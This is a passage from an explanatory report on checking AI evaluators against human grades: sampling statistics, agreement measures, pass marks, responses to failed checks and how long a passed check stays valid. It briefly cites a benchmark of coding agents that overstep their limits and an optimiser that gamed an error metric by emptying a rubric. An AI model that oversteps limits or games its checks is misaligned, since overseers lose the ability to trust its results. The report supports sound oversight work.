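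In this example, the human grades alone also gave 80%, so the benefit of adding the AI verdicts is a smaller margin of error. A random sample of 300 answers may include too many good ones, but the evaluator's verdicts on them will usually be high too, so the difference between the human grades and the AI verdicts varies less from sample to sample than either does alone. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(D/n + V/N), where D is the variance of the differences on the n answers that people graded and V is the variance of the AI verdicts on all N answers.

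A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely they follow the human grades. For a large enough sample, this keeps a poor evaluator from making the estimate worse than human grades alone. The table gives the margins for 300 random human grades when 80% of answers are good and sensitivity is 0.95:

| Method | Specificity 0.80 | Specificity 0.60 |
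|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±4.5 points | ±4.5 points |
| Correction formula | ±4.0 points | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.0 points | ±3.6 points |

Theory explains the order of the last three rows. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples when the human-graded items are a random subset of the whole. For pass/fail grades, they also showed that PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient estimator possible under those conditions.

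Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies PPI++ to common statistical tests. It reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human grades for each system or version, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These minimums are meant for estimating and comparing average scores. They are far too low for certifying an AI evaluator, because 30 of the company's answers would include only about six bad ones.

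The gain from adding AI verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with human grades. If people grade n of N items, their grades combined with the AI verdicts are worth about n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)] human grades alone. Before the company's evaluator declined, its ρ² was 0.56, so 300 human grades were worth about 680. After the decline, ρ² was 0.36 and they were worth about 470. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using an AI evaluator if ρ² is below 0.2.

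The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, evaluators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect", produced false differences between equally good systems about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test.

In a demonstration with synthetic data, an evaluator that favoured long texts compared two versions of a writing assistant on a 25-point scale. Its scores agreed well with human grades overall (intraclass correlation 0.83). The new version wrote better but shorter texts, and the evaluator's raw scores showed no real difference between the versions. With 15 human grades for each version, evalstats estimated the new version's lead at 1.43 points, close to the 1.5 built into the data.

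The check requires human grades that nobody has used to improve the evaluator. If a developer reads 300 graded answers and edits the prompt until the evaluator grades them correctly, its accuracy on those answers will overstate its accuracy on new ones. The company therefore needs one set of graded answers for tuning and another for the check.

Using several AI evaluators together can require even more human grades. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, use separate human grades to choose the evaluators, learn how to combine their verdicts and validate the result. Seven pass/fail evaluators can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, so a few hundred grades would leave many patterns with hardly any examples. In 16 of 20 comparisons on real data, simpler ways of combining verdicts had a lower error than a table of every pattern.

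### Reusing old grades after the data change

Prediction-powered inference would be the better choice for estimating the pass rate if humans graded a fresh random sample every week. But a company with a 60-day validity period will usually want to reuse the grades from its last human check, so any changes since then matter. In the table, the last check found a true pass rate of 80%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The evaluator had as many wrong passes as wrong fails at that time, so the rectifier was zero.

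| Change since the human check | True pass rate now | Reported rate | Correction with old figures | Prediction-powered inference with old rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More answers are bad (label drift) | 70% | 72.5% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Specificity falls to 0.60 (evaluator drift) | 80% | 84% | 85.3% | 84% |

The correction formula works under label drift because it requires only that the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between AI and human grades to stay the same, and that difference depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the true pass rate at 50% and varied the rate in the older human-graded data from 25% to 75%. Of the two methods, only the correction formula stayed unbiased.

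Neither method can use old grades to correct for evaluator drift. The correction formula can also fail when the chatbot starts getting new kinds of questions, because the evaluator may be worse at judging the answers to them. Lee and colleagues note that length, style or the type of prompt could affect the evaluator's accuracy, and suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for, say, short and long answers.

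Other researchers are trying to make the estimates less fragile. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes versions of the method for cases where the human-graded items have a different mix of inputs from the rest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the evaluator's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary by kind of output. Both still need human grades that reflect how the evaluator behaves now.

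### The most an AI evaluator can save

An AI evaluator can replace only a limited number of human grades, however many verdicts it produces. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an evaluator no more accurate than the system it grades can reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that, for pass/fail grades, no unbiased method can make human grades worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the evaluator agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated system passes. The gain is therefore at most a factor of two. Roughly speaking, an evaluator that makes mistakes as often as the system fails provides little information about the failure rate.

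The company's evaluator does a little better than the limit because the chatbot is mediocre. Before the evaluator declined, it agreed with people on 92% of answers, while only 80% of the chatbot's answers were good. Its verdicts made each human grade worth 2.3 grades used alone. If the chatbot improved until 95% of its answers were good, and the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, agreement would be 94%, just below the chatbot's share of good answers, and each human grade would be worth only 1.5.

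In practice, Dorner and colleagues often found gains well below two. They calculated the best possible gain for several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. With pass/fail verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the evaluator express its confidence as a probability raised the gain, but it stayed below two when the model being graded was at least as good as the evaluator. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but a more capable evaluator faces the same limit if the systems it grades have improved just as much.

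The limit has exceptions, several of which Dorner and colleagues point out. Grading can be much easier than the task, as when the evaluator is given the refund policy but the chatbot has to find the right page. An evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades has a limit of four instead of two. The proof also covers only random sampling, so stratified sampling could do somewhat better. But in their experiments, adding AI verdicts to a stratified sample of the best models' answers rarely more than doubled the sample's value.

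The theorem also applies to crowd workers. If their majority vote is less accurate than the chatbot, it can at most double the value of expert grades, however many workers the company hires. The theorem concerns only the average pass rate. A company that wants to know whether its evaluator still catches bad answers needs people to find and grade enough bad answers, and the theorem does not reduce the number needed.

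A recency rule can save more human grading by making an assumption the proof doesn't allow, which is that the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the check. If they do, the company can use the same 300 grades to correct eight weekly pass rates during a 60-day validity period. Dorner and colleagues warn that an evaluator's bias can vary so much between the models it evaluates that, without further assumptions, the bias has to be estimated again for each model. If the evaluator or the chatbot changes in the second week, the company could publish six or seven wrong pass rates before the next check is due.

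## Setting the pass mark and what happens after a failed check

A human check gives the company two sets of grades for the same answers, one from people and one from the AI evaluator, and a pass mark decides whether they are close enough. The company can set a minimum level of agreement, limit the kind of error that does it more harm, or require only that the evaluator agree with people about as closely as people agree with one another. A bad evaluator can pass under any of these marks, though in different ways.

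### Agreement, and agreement corrected for chance

A fixed level of agreement, such as 90%, is easy to explain, but if only 5% of the chatbot's answers deserve a fail, a program that passes every answer reaches 95% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader passes an answer. Here people pass 95% of answers and the program passes 100%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, or 0.95. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0 and the program fails the check.

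But kappa also changes with the share of bad answers. Before its decline, the company's evaluator has a kappa of 0.75 if 20% of answers are bad, 0.55 if 5% are and 0.22 if 1% are. So if the chatbot improved, a sound evaluator could fall below a fixed kappa mark without having changed. On the current chatbot, the evaluator still has a kappa of 0.59 after its specificity drops to 0.60, which is higher than the 0.55 the sound evaluator would get on a chatbot with 5% bad answers.

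*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect in data from eye examinations that judged whether animals were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but both said yes to 52 of those, and kappa was only 0.18. Rearranging the data to split the shared verdicts almost evenly between yes and no kept agreement at 88% but raised kappa to 0.77. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human graders on one category of violation. On two categories where violations hardly ever occurred, a few disagreements brought its kappa just below zero.

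*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's J, the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1, because it does not depend on how common failures are. However, J weights both error rates equally. After its decline, the company's evaluator passes 95% of good answers and catches 60% of bad ones, so its J is 0.55. An evaluator that passed 60% of good answers and caught 95% of bad ones would have the same J, but a company worried about bad answers would much prefer it.

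### A limit on the costlier error

For Netflix, approving a bad recommendation text is a worse error than rejecting a good one, because the bad text can reach subscribers while the good one merely goes back for rewriting. Kong and colleagues therefore gave specificity three times the weight of sensitivity when they tuned their AI evaluators. A weighted score still lets a large enough gain in sensitivity make up for a loss in specificity. Separate minimums, like the customer-service company's 0.90 for sensitivity and 0.75 for specificity, prevent that.

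The company also has to decide how sure it wants to be. Its sample of 300 contains about 60 bad answers, so a measured specificity of 0.75 means catching 45 of them. To be 95% confident that the true specificity is above 0.75, the company would have to require the evaluator to catch 51.

| True specificity | Chance of catching at least 45 of 60 | Chance of catching at least 51 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
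| 0.60 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 24% | under 1% |
| 0.80 | 87% | 21% |
| 0.90 | over 99% | 93% |

The stricter requirement rejects a sound evaluator with a specificity of 0.80 about four times out of five. It makes sense where a missed failure is dangerous, or where the company can afford a larger sample. The looser requirement rejects the same evaluator 13% of the time. With a check every 60 days, that is a false alarm about every 15 months, so the company will need its fallback even if the evaluator stays sound.

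### The alternative annotator test

Neither kind of mark accounts for how hard the task is for people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed comparing the AI with individual human graders. Its results show why a fixed accuracy mark can mislead. GPT-4o matched the human majority's label on only 38% of items in a task with 16 kinds of word association, but it passed the test because pairs of people agreed only 33% of the time. It failed on a task comparing chatbot conversations, although it matched the majority on 68% of items.

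The test needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It leaves out one person at a time and asks, for each item, whether the AI's grade or that person's agrees better with the grades of the others. A tie counts for both. The AI beats the person if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that:

share of items where the AI does at least as well > share where the person does at least as well − ε

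The AI passes if it beats at least half of the human graders, after a correction for running several tests at once. With three graders, it has to beat two.

The allowance ε makes the check easier to pass because the AI is cheaper than human graders. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the graders are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. In their experiments, with models from 2024, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset if ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed if it was below 0.05. A company that hires experts because mistakes are dangerous would get the most lenient default, so it should choose a smaller ε. Calderon and colleagues accept the consequences of mistakes as a reason to use a different value.

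Rare failures are a problem for this test too. If 5% of answers are bad, a program that approves every answer does worse than a careful expert on only 5% of items. That is well within an allowance of 0.2, so the program passes. Calderon and colleagues give a similar example from ratings of summaries, where 89% of the items received the top score for consistency and an AI that always gave the top score would have passed. They offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels, and a company with few bad answers should use that version.

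The original test also requires the same people to grade all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures agreement among the three using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. The AI passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%, with allowance for chance. When each model used its best prompting method, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets.

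One dataset contained photographs with known correct labels, so the test's results could be checked against actual accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. People were 94% accurate on those photographs, which made them a good standard for an AI. In simulations with very inconsistent graders, an AI that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

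### The weekly check at Netflix

Netflix has put a relative standard into regular use. Three AI evaluators each check one of the three criteria that every text must meet before it can reach subscribers. If a text fails, the model that wrote it receives the evaluator's reason and gets up to three more attempts before the system drops the text.

Each week Netflix draws about 300 texts for people to grade. The sample has the same proportions every week of texts that passed at once, passed after revision or were dropped by the system. It favours newer titles, where Netflix expects drift to appear first. At least three raters grade each text, and the majority grade becomes the standard.

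Kong and colleagues then score the evaluator, and each rater individually, against the majority. They use sensitivity, specificity and the share of human-failed texts that the evaluator also fails for the same reason. On every measure, they require:

evaluator's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The evaluator has to meet this standard on the whole sample and again on new titles alone, so good results on familiar titles can't offset poor ones on new releases. If it falls short on any measure, an alert starts retuning, and another model rewrites the evaluator's rubric using the enlarged collection of human grades. The new rubric goes live only after manual review, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

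The evaluators met the standard every week during a five-week test on tens of millions of subscribers, so they were not retuned. Kong and colleagues say they have tested the automatic response only offline. They also do not describe any plan for people to take over the grading during a repair. The test is good evidence that a large company can run weekly human checks, but it does not show how a company would recover from a failed one.

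Even when the weekly grading triggered no alert, reviewers kept finding problems that might not show up in the agreement scores, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. Some texts met every criterion and still read oddly. When such problems recur, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the evaluators follow.

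### Careless raters lower the mark

Kong and colleagues let the pass mark vary so that the evaluator isn't penalised in a week when people also find the texts hard. But their formula cannot distinguish hard texts from careless raters.

Suppose three raters grade the customer-service company's answers. They never fail a good answer, but each misses some of the bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to one another's and to the evaluator's. Leaving aside chance variation, the Netflix formula gives these pass marks for specificity:

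| Share of bad answers each rater misses | Raters' average specificity | Standard deviation | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 5% and 7% | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 25% each | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 5%, 25% and 45% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The company's faulty evaluator, with a specificity of 0.60, fails when the careful raters' scores set the pass mark but passes when the uneven raters' scores do. Even the sound evaluator, at 0.80, would fail the mark set by the careful raters. Unevenness lowers the mark more than shared carelessness does, because the mark depends on the standard deviation, which measures how far the raters' scores differ. With only three raters, one bad rater can lower the mark enough for a faulty evaluator to pass.

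When the pass mark is fixed, human mistakes usually lower the evaluator's score. A single error-prone grader can make a perfect evaluator fail. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct estimates of the evaluator's performance for human error, but the correction requires knowing how often the graders are wrong and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

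Noisy human grades can make an AI look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found this in real data from a task in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Over all the items, people's agreement with one another was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, and Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the majority was 0.72, which makes the model look as good as a person. But on the items where all five people gave the same answer, the model disagreed with them 11% of the time. Its apparent advantage came from items that divided the people, where it agreed with the majority more than the people agreed with one another.

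A company that wants the flexibility of a relative standard can add a fixed minimum, so that an evaluator with specificity below 0.75 fails regardless of how well the raters perform. It should also score the evaluator separately on answers where the raters are unanimous, since errors on those answers are unlikely to be explained by difficulty.

### Earning lighter checks

An evaluator that keeps passing could reasonably face fewer checks. In 1943, H. F. Dodge introduced a well-known method for reducing inspection of goods coming off a production line. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, an inspector examines every unit until i units in a row are free of defects. The inspector then examines only a fraction f of the units, and goes back to examining every unit as soon as a defect turns up.

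For an AI evaluator, the units are its verdicts and a defect is a verdict that people disagree with. If a share p of verdicts are defective, the share that people end up inspecting is:

share inspected = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

The term (1 − p)^i is the probability that i verdicts in a row are clean. If i = 50, f = 0.1 and 2% of verdicts are defective, that probability is 0.364, and people inspect 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.364), or about 23%, of verdicts. On average, they inspect 87 verdicts before switching to lighter checking, which then lasts for about 500 verdicts. If 10% are defective, the probability falls to 0.005, and people inspect about 96% of verdicts.

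The formula gives a long-run average. In simulations by Mayureesawan, it was a very good approximation for production runs of at least 2,000 units. It assumes that the defect rate stays constant and that inspectors never make mistakes. If 10% of verdicts were wrong but inspectors missed four out of five of these, they would see a defect rate of 2% and inspect only 23% of verdicts. A standard from the industrial standards body ASTM includes a "checking inspection" for this problem, in which the supplier checks the screening crew's work by reinspecting a sample of units the crew has already examined.

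Applying Dodge's plan to individual answers would require too much human grading for the company. The company's evaluator was wrong on 8% of answers even when it was sound, so people would have had to grade about 88% of all answers. The plan is more practical when applied to whole checks. The company could run its 300-answer check every week, cut back to a random quarter of weeks after four passes in a row, and return to weekly checks after a failure. By the same formula, it would check the sound evaluator in about 37% of weeks and the faulty one in practically every week. The validity period would still limit the gap between checks.

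### Responding to a failure

The right response to a failed check depends on how the evaluator's verdicts are used. If managers use them only to follow the weekly pass rate, people can replace the evaluator by grading a sample. If the verdicts decide which answers reach customers, as at Netflix, the company must have people grade every answer, hold the answers back, or send them out unscreened.

| Response | What the company gets | Staff needed at one minute per answer |
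|---|---|---|
| People grade 300 answers a week | The pass rate, to within about 4.5 points | 5 hours a week for one expert, or 11 for two experts and an adjudicator |
| People grade all 100,000 answers | A verdict on every answer | About 42 full-time graders |
| Suspension | No verdicts, but no wrong ones either | No graders, but a manager with the authority to stop the system |
| Correcting the pass rate | A better average, with individual verdicts still unreliable | An analyst, and the human grades from the failed check |
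| Repairing the evaluator | An evaluator that may pass a new check | A developer, and 5 to 11 expert hours for each new check |
| Regrading 300 stored answers from each of the past nine weeks | Corrected past pass rates | About 45 hours |

These figures change greatly when the items are longer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three people graded each conversation between a customer and a voice agent, and a fourth, senior grader handled cases of high disagreement. Grading a conversation took 24 to 36 minutes, and a grader finished 10 to 15 in a working day. At that pace, having three people grade each of 300 conversations would take 60 to 90 person-days, or a working week for 12 to 18 people. A company in that position would need to train those people before a check fails.

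Suspending an evaluator can cause little disruption or a great deal. Netflix can leave out a recommendation text and lose little, but a customer asking about a refund still needs an answer. If a company suspended the evaluator that screens its replies to customers, it would probably have to send more customers to human agents, which requires a different kind of staff.

Correcting the pass rate is the quickest repair, but with a specificity of 0.60, the corrected rate is at best slightly more precise than an estimate from the 300 human grades alone. The company also can't use it to find out which customers got a bad answer.

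The company also has to decide what to do about old verdicts. The evaluator could have worsened at any time since its last passed check, so with a 60-day validity period, almost nine weeks of verdicts are in doubt. Weekly results from the fixed anchor set could narrow that period. Regrading a sample from each week is enough to correct the managers' chart. Finding the individual customers who received bad answers is much more work, because the faulty evaluator passed about 84,000 answers a week and reading each week's answers would take 1,400 hours.

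Once a repaired evaluator has passed a new check, it can shorten the search by regrading the stored answers, so that people read only the ones it fails. If it flagged only the 4,000 bad answers a week that it used to catch, people would need about 67 hours to confirm them for each week of backlog. It would still miss another 4,000 bad answers a week, because it missed those even when it was working properly.

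After a narrow failure, the easiest response is to repeat the check and hope for a better sample. An evaluator with a true specificity of 0.70 has a 24% chance of passing at the company's mark of 0.75, and a 57% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. It is reasonable to request a second sample, but the company should combine it with the first and judge the evaluator on all 600 answers.

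### Why repair items cannot certify the repair

The mistakes found in a failed check help the developer repair the evaluator, but the repaired evaluator will score too well on the same sample. If the developer pasted the 24 missed bad answers into the evaluator's prompt, the evaluator might catch all 60 bad answers in the sample and still miss 40% of new ones.

The same thing can happen without copying. Suppose the developer tries 20 new prompts, each with a true specificity of 0.70, and keeps the one that does best on the same 60 answers. If the prompts' mistakes were unrelated, at least one prompt would reach 0.75 more than 99% of the time. Real prompts tend to share mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but part of the best prompt's score would still be due to luck. On 60 new bad answers, that prompt would pass only 24% of the time.

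Fresh items don't help if the pass mark is poor. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the prompt of an AI evaluator for computer code. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the evaluator stopped returning usable ratings and the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric. A constant 3 would probably have done about as well on new code, so a fresh sample scored in the same way could have missed the problem. Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity would have caught it, because an evaluator that gives every item the same verdict scores zero on one of them.

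The company can avoid reuse by passing graded answers from the check to the developer but never back. Netflix does part of this by adding each weekly sample to the tuning pool after Kong and colleagues have used it to look for drift. A recency rule would then require a rubric tuned on that pool to pass on a later sample before it went live.

Reserving a set of answers delays overfitting only a little if the developer keeps consulting them. Wahi's system raises a warning when a new prompt improves the score on the tuning items but not on the reserved ones. This is a good way to catch overfitting during a repair, but a developer who discards every prompt that does badly on the reserved items is choosing prompts by those items too. The final check therefore needs answers that have played no part in the repair.

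## How long a passed check stays valid

A passed human check describes the AI evaluator as it was when people graded the sample. A recency rule can make the pass expire on a fixed date, after a triggering event, or at whichever comes first.

A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce, and it requires a new check even if nobody has noticed a change. Some hiring rules set the limit at one year. But a check can become outdated before it expires. If a provider replaces the grading model the day after a human check, a 60-day limit lets the company use the new model for almost two months on evidence about the old one.

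Triggers prompt a new check as soon as something changes and require no effort otherwise, but they work only if somebody notices and reports the change. RecGPT Team's *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a trigger-based rule at the Chinese shopping app Taobao, where language models infer shoppers' interests, predict what they might want and write short explanations of the recommendations. AI evaluators trained on human grades help assess this output. At each major version update, experts grade recent outputs, and the team compares their grades with the evaluators'. If an evaluator has become substantially worse, the team trains it further on the new grades.

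The team also explains that an evaluator that never changes becomes outdated as shoppers change their habits, new kinds of product appear, and the business revises its standards. Any of these can happen between version updates, when the procedure doesn't require a check. A date limit would require one even without an update. The customer-service company has both a 60-day limit and a list of events that trigger an earlier check.

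### Which triggers an outside user can see

A company that pays for access to a commercial model can't see every change that ought to end the validity period.

| Trigger | What the company can see |
|---|---|
| It switches to another evaluator model | Everything, since it makes the switch |
| The provider changes the model behind the same name | Often nothing |
| The provider retires the model | A notice, or an error message |
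| Someone edits the grading prompt, the settings or the software that reads the verdicts | Everything, if the company logs such edits |
| A new version of the evaluated system goes live | Its own releases, but not hidden updates to a rented model underneath |
| A new kind of item appears | Product launches and policy changes, but not a slow shift in customers' questions |

The company can detect some of the hidden changes. It can choose a model version that the provider promises to keep fixed, and store any version identifier returned with each verdict. It can also have the evaluator regrade the fixed anchor set every week, which takes no human labour. A clear shift in the verdicts can itself trigger a new human check.

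When customers' questions shift slowly, each week looks much like the one before, so the company needs a threshold. It could sort answers by topic and end the validity period when, say, more than 10% of a week's answers concern topics that were rare or missing in the last check.

Triggers can also be too sensitive. If the chatbot's developers release a new version every week and each release ends the validity period, the company has to grade 300 answers a week. It could follow Taobao and count only major updates, but it would then need the date limit more, because ten small releases can add up to a large change. It has less reason to exempt small edits to the grading prompt, since a few words can change the verdict on many answers. The developer can release several of those edits together so that one check covers them all.

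### How long a bad change goes uncaught

Suppose the company runs a human check every T months, and each check has a probability d of detecting a particular bad change. The change is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so the next check is T/2 months away on average. Detecting the change takes 1/d checks on average, which means waiting another 1/d − 1 intervals after that next check. Adding the two waits gives:

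average time uncaught = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If each check has a 0.8 chance of catching a bad change (d = 0.8), the change goes uncaught for an average of 0.75T, where T is the time between checks. With monthly checks, that is 0.75 months, during which the AI evaluator grades about 325,000 of the chatbot's answers. With quarterly checks, it is 2.25 months and about 975,000 answers. Most of those verdicts are still right. But if the evaluator's specificity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, it wrongly passes an extra 4,000 answers a week. By the time the change is caught, that adds up to about 13,000 answers with monthly checks and 39,000 with quarterly checks.

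Some changes go undetected for much longer than average. At a d of 0.8, one change in 25 is missed by two checks in a row, and with quarterly checks it remains undetected for more than six months.

A trigger removes the first wait, T/2, if the company sees the change and runs a check before using the evaluator again. The average then falls to T(1/d − 1), or 0.25T. With quarterly checks, that is 0.75 months, the same as with monthly checks and no triggers. For hidden changes the average is still 2.25 months, so the date limit should depend mainly on how much damage a hidden change could do.

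The formula assumes that if one check misses a change, the next is just as likely to catch it. That is reasonable if the first check missed the change because of an unlucky sample. But if the graders misread the refund policy in the same way as the evaluator, every check will miss the mistake.

### Frequent small checks or rare large ones

The probability of detection depends on how many bad answers people grade. A company that can grade 300 answers every 60 days could instead grade 100 every 20 days, or 900 every 180 days. The table assumes that a fifth of the answers in each sample are bad and that the evaluator has to catch at least 75% of the bad ones to pass.

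| Schedule | Days uncaught if specificity falls to 0.60 | Days uncaught if it falls to 0.70 | False alarms a year if it stays at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers every 20 days | 13 | 24 | 3.6 |
| 300 answers every 60 days | 31 | 49 | 0.8 |
| 900 answers every 180 days | 90 | 106 | 0.1 |

Frequent small checks catch both declines sooner. A check on 100 answers misses a fall to 0.70 about 42% of the time, compared with 8% for a check on 900, but the company can run nine of the smaller checks in the same period.

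The drawback is more false alarms. With checks on 100 answers, a sound evaluator fails one about every 100 days. A false alarm does little harm if the fallback is five hours of human grading a week, but it would be very expensive if people had to grade all 100,000 answers.

The company can ease this trade-off by grading 100 answers every 20 days and judging the evaluator on the latest three samples pooled together. It would then catch a fall to 0.60 in about three weeks on average, and a sound evaluator would fail about 2.4 checks a year. After any trigger, the company should drop the older samples from the pool, because they came from a system that no longer exists.

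With a fixed sample size, the company can also calculate the cheapest interval. Let k be the cost of one check, r the number of bad changes per day, and h the harm that an uncaught change does each day. The daily cost of checking is k/T, and the expected daily harm is r × h × T(1/d − 1/2), with T now in days. Their sum is lowest when:

T = √[k / (r × h × (1/d − 1/2))]

Suppose a check takes 11 hours of expert time, and specificity falls to 0.60 twice a year. Each fall adds about 570 wrong passes a day. If the company would spend one minute of expert time to prevent ten wrong passes, each fall does harm equal to 57 minutes of expert time a day, and the best interval between checks is about 64 days. If it would spend a minute to prevent a single wrong pass, the best interval is about 20 days. The 60-day period therefore suits a company that considers a wrong pass a minor harm.

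Because of the square root, bad changes have to become four times as frequent before the best interval halves. A rough guess at r is therefore good enough to start with. (The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, which would lengthen the interval somewhat.)

### How fast evaluators go out of date

The available measurements describe sudden jumps better than gradual decline. If the five version changes in Sunkavalli's audit were typical, we can be 95% confident that more than half of all version changes alter how severely an evaluator marks. That is a good reason to require a new human check whenever the model version changes, but it doesn't show how often providers change a model without announcing it.

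Netflix's five weeks without a failed check are more reassuring, but an evaluator with a 45% chance of failing each weekly check would still pass five in a row about 5% of the time. A company needs 59 passes in a row, which takes more than a year, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of weekly checks fail.

The RecGPT Team does not report how fast its evaluators lose agreement with experts, or how large a loss counts as substantial. A revised standard causes concept drift on a known day, so a company can treat the revision as a trigger for a new check. New habits and products, which may also cause label drift, arrive gradually, so the time limit on a passed check has to cover them.

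Taobao's figures are a real example of overall accuracy hiding low specificity. Its evaluator for shoppers' interests agreed with experts on 68% of outputs before the team trained it on human grades, and on 77% afterwards. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that specificity rose from about 0.12 to 0.61, while sensitivity fell from 0.98 to 0.86. If the evaluator returned to its original performance, accuracy would drop by only nine points, but the share of bad outputs it catches would fall from about 61% to 12%.

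Old human grades also lose value at different speeds. When the team retrains an evaluator, it favours recent grades for the common verdicts but adds grades from several earlier rounds for the rare ones, which have too few recent examples. A company with few bad answers will probably have to train on older grades too. The human check should still use only recent grades, because its purpose is to show how the evaluator performs now.

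To estimate its own value of r, the company can log every trigger and the result of the check that followed. If checks keep failing after prompt edits and passing after chatbot releases, it can grade more answers after prompt edits and fewer after releases. Six checks a year will not produce a precise estimate, so a new evaluator should start with a short validity period.

### How auditors reuse old tests

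Financial auditors settled a similar question long before anyone used AI evaluators. They test a company's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts. Some controls are automated, such as a program that blocks payment of any invoice a manager hasn't approved. Retesting the program every year takes time, even though it may not have changed.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) allows a strategy called benchmarking for entirely automated controls, on the grounds that they generally don't break down through human failure. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating that test, under two conditions:

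- The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
- The auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed since the baseline.

Benchmarking suits a control better if the auditor can match it to a defined program, if the program seldom changes, and if a reliable report lists when each program in use was compiled. Compilation dates can be evidence that nobody has altered the code. The auditor also has to consider the data the program depends on, because a changed rate table can make an interest calculation wrong even if the code stays the same. For an AI evaluator, the grading prompt and any policy text in it are the equivalent of that table.

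AS 2201 requires a new baseline "after a period of time" but doesn't specify how long. The auditor bases the period on the quality of the company's computer controls, any changes to the program, other related tests, the consequences of an error, and whether business conditions have changed. In the standard's example, a control designed for a file with only positive amounts stops working when the company starts to record credits as negative amounts, even though the program hasn't changed.

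The international standard, ISA 330, does set a limit. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the UK edition. FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022) lets auditors reuse evidence from earlier audits on these terms:

| Situation | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|
| Any control with an old test | Look for significant changes, by asking staff and also by observing or inspecting |
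| A change that affects the relevance of the old test | Test the control in the current audit |
| No such change | Test the control at least once in every third audit |
| A control over a significant risk | Test it in the current period, whether or not it has changed |

The standard therefore combines triggers with a date limit, and it bars old evidence where the risk is greatest. The customer-service company could likewise require a current check for answers that may reveal personal data, no matter how stable the evaluator looks.

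The third audit is the latest point at which the control must be tested again. Weak computer controls, changes of staff or heavy reliance on the control can shorten the interval. The auditor must also consider whether leaving a control unchanged creates a risk because circumstances have changed. For example, an AI evaluator might still apply last year's refund policy after the policy has changed.

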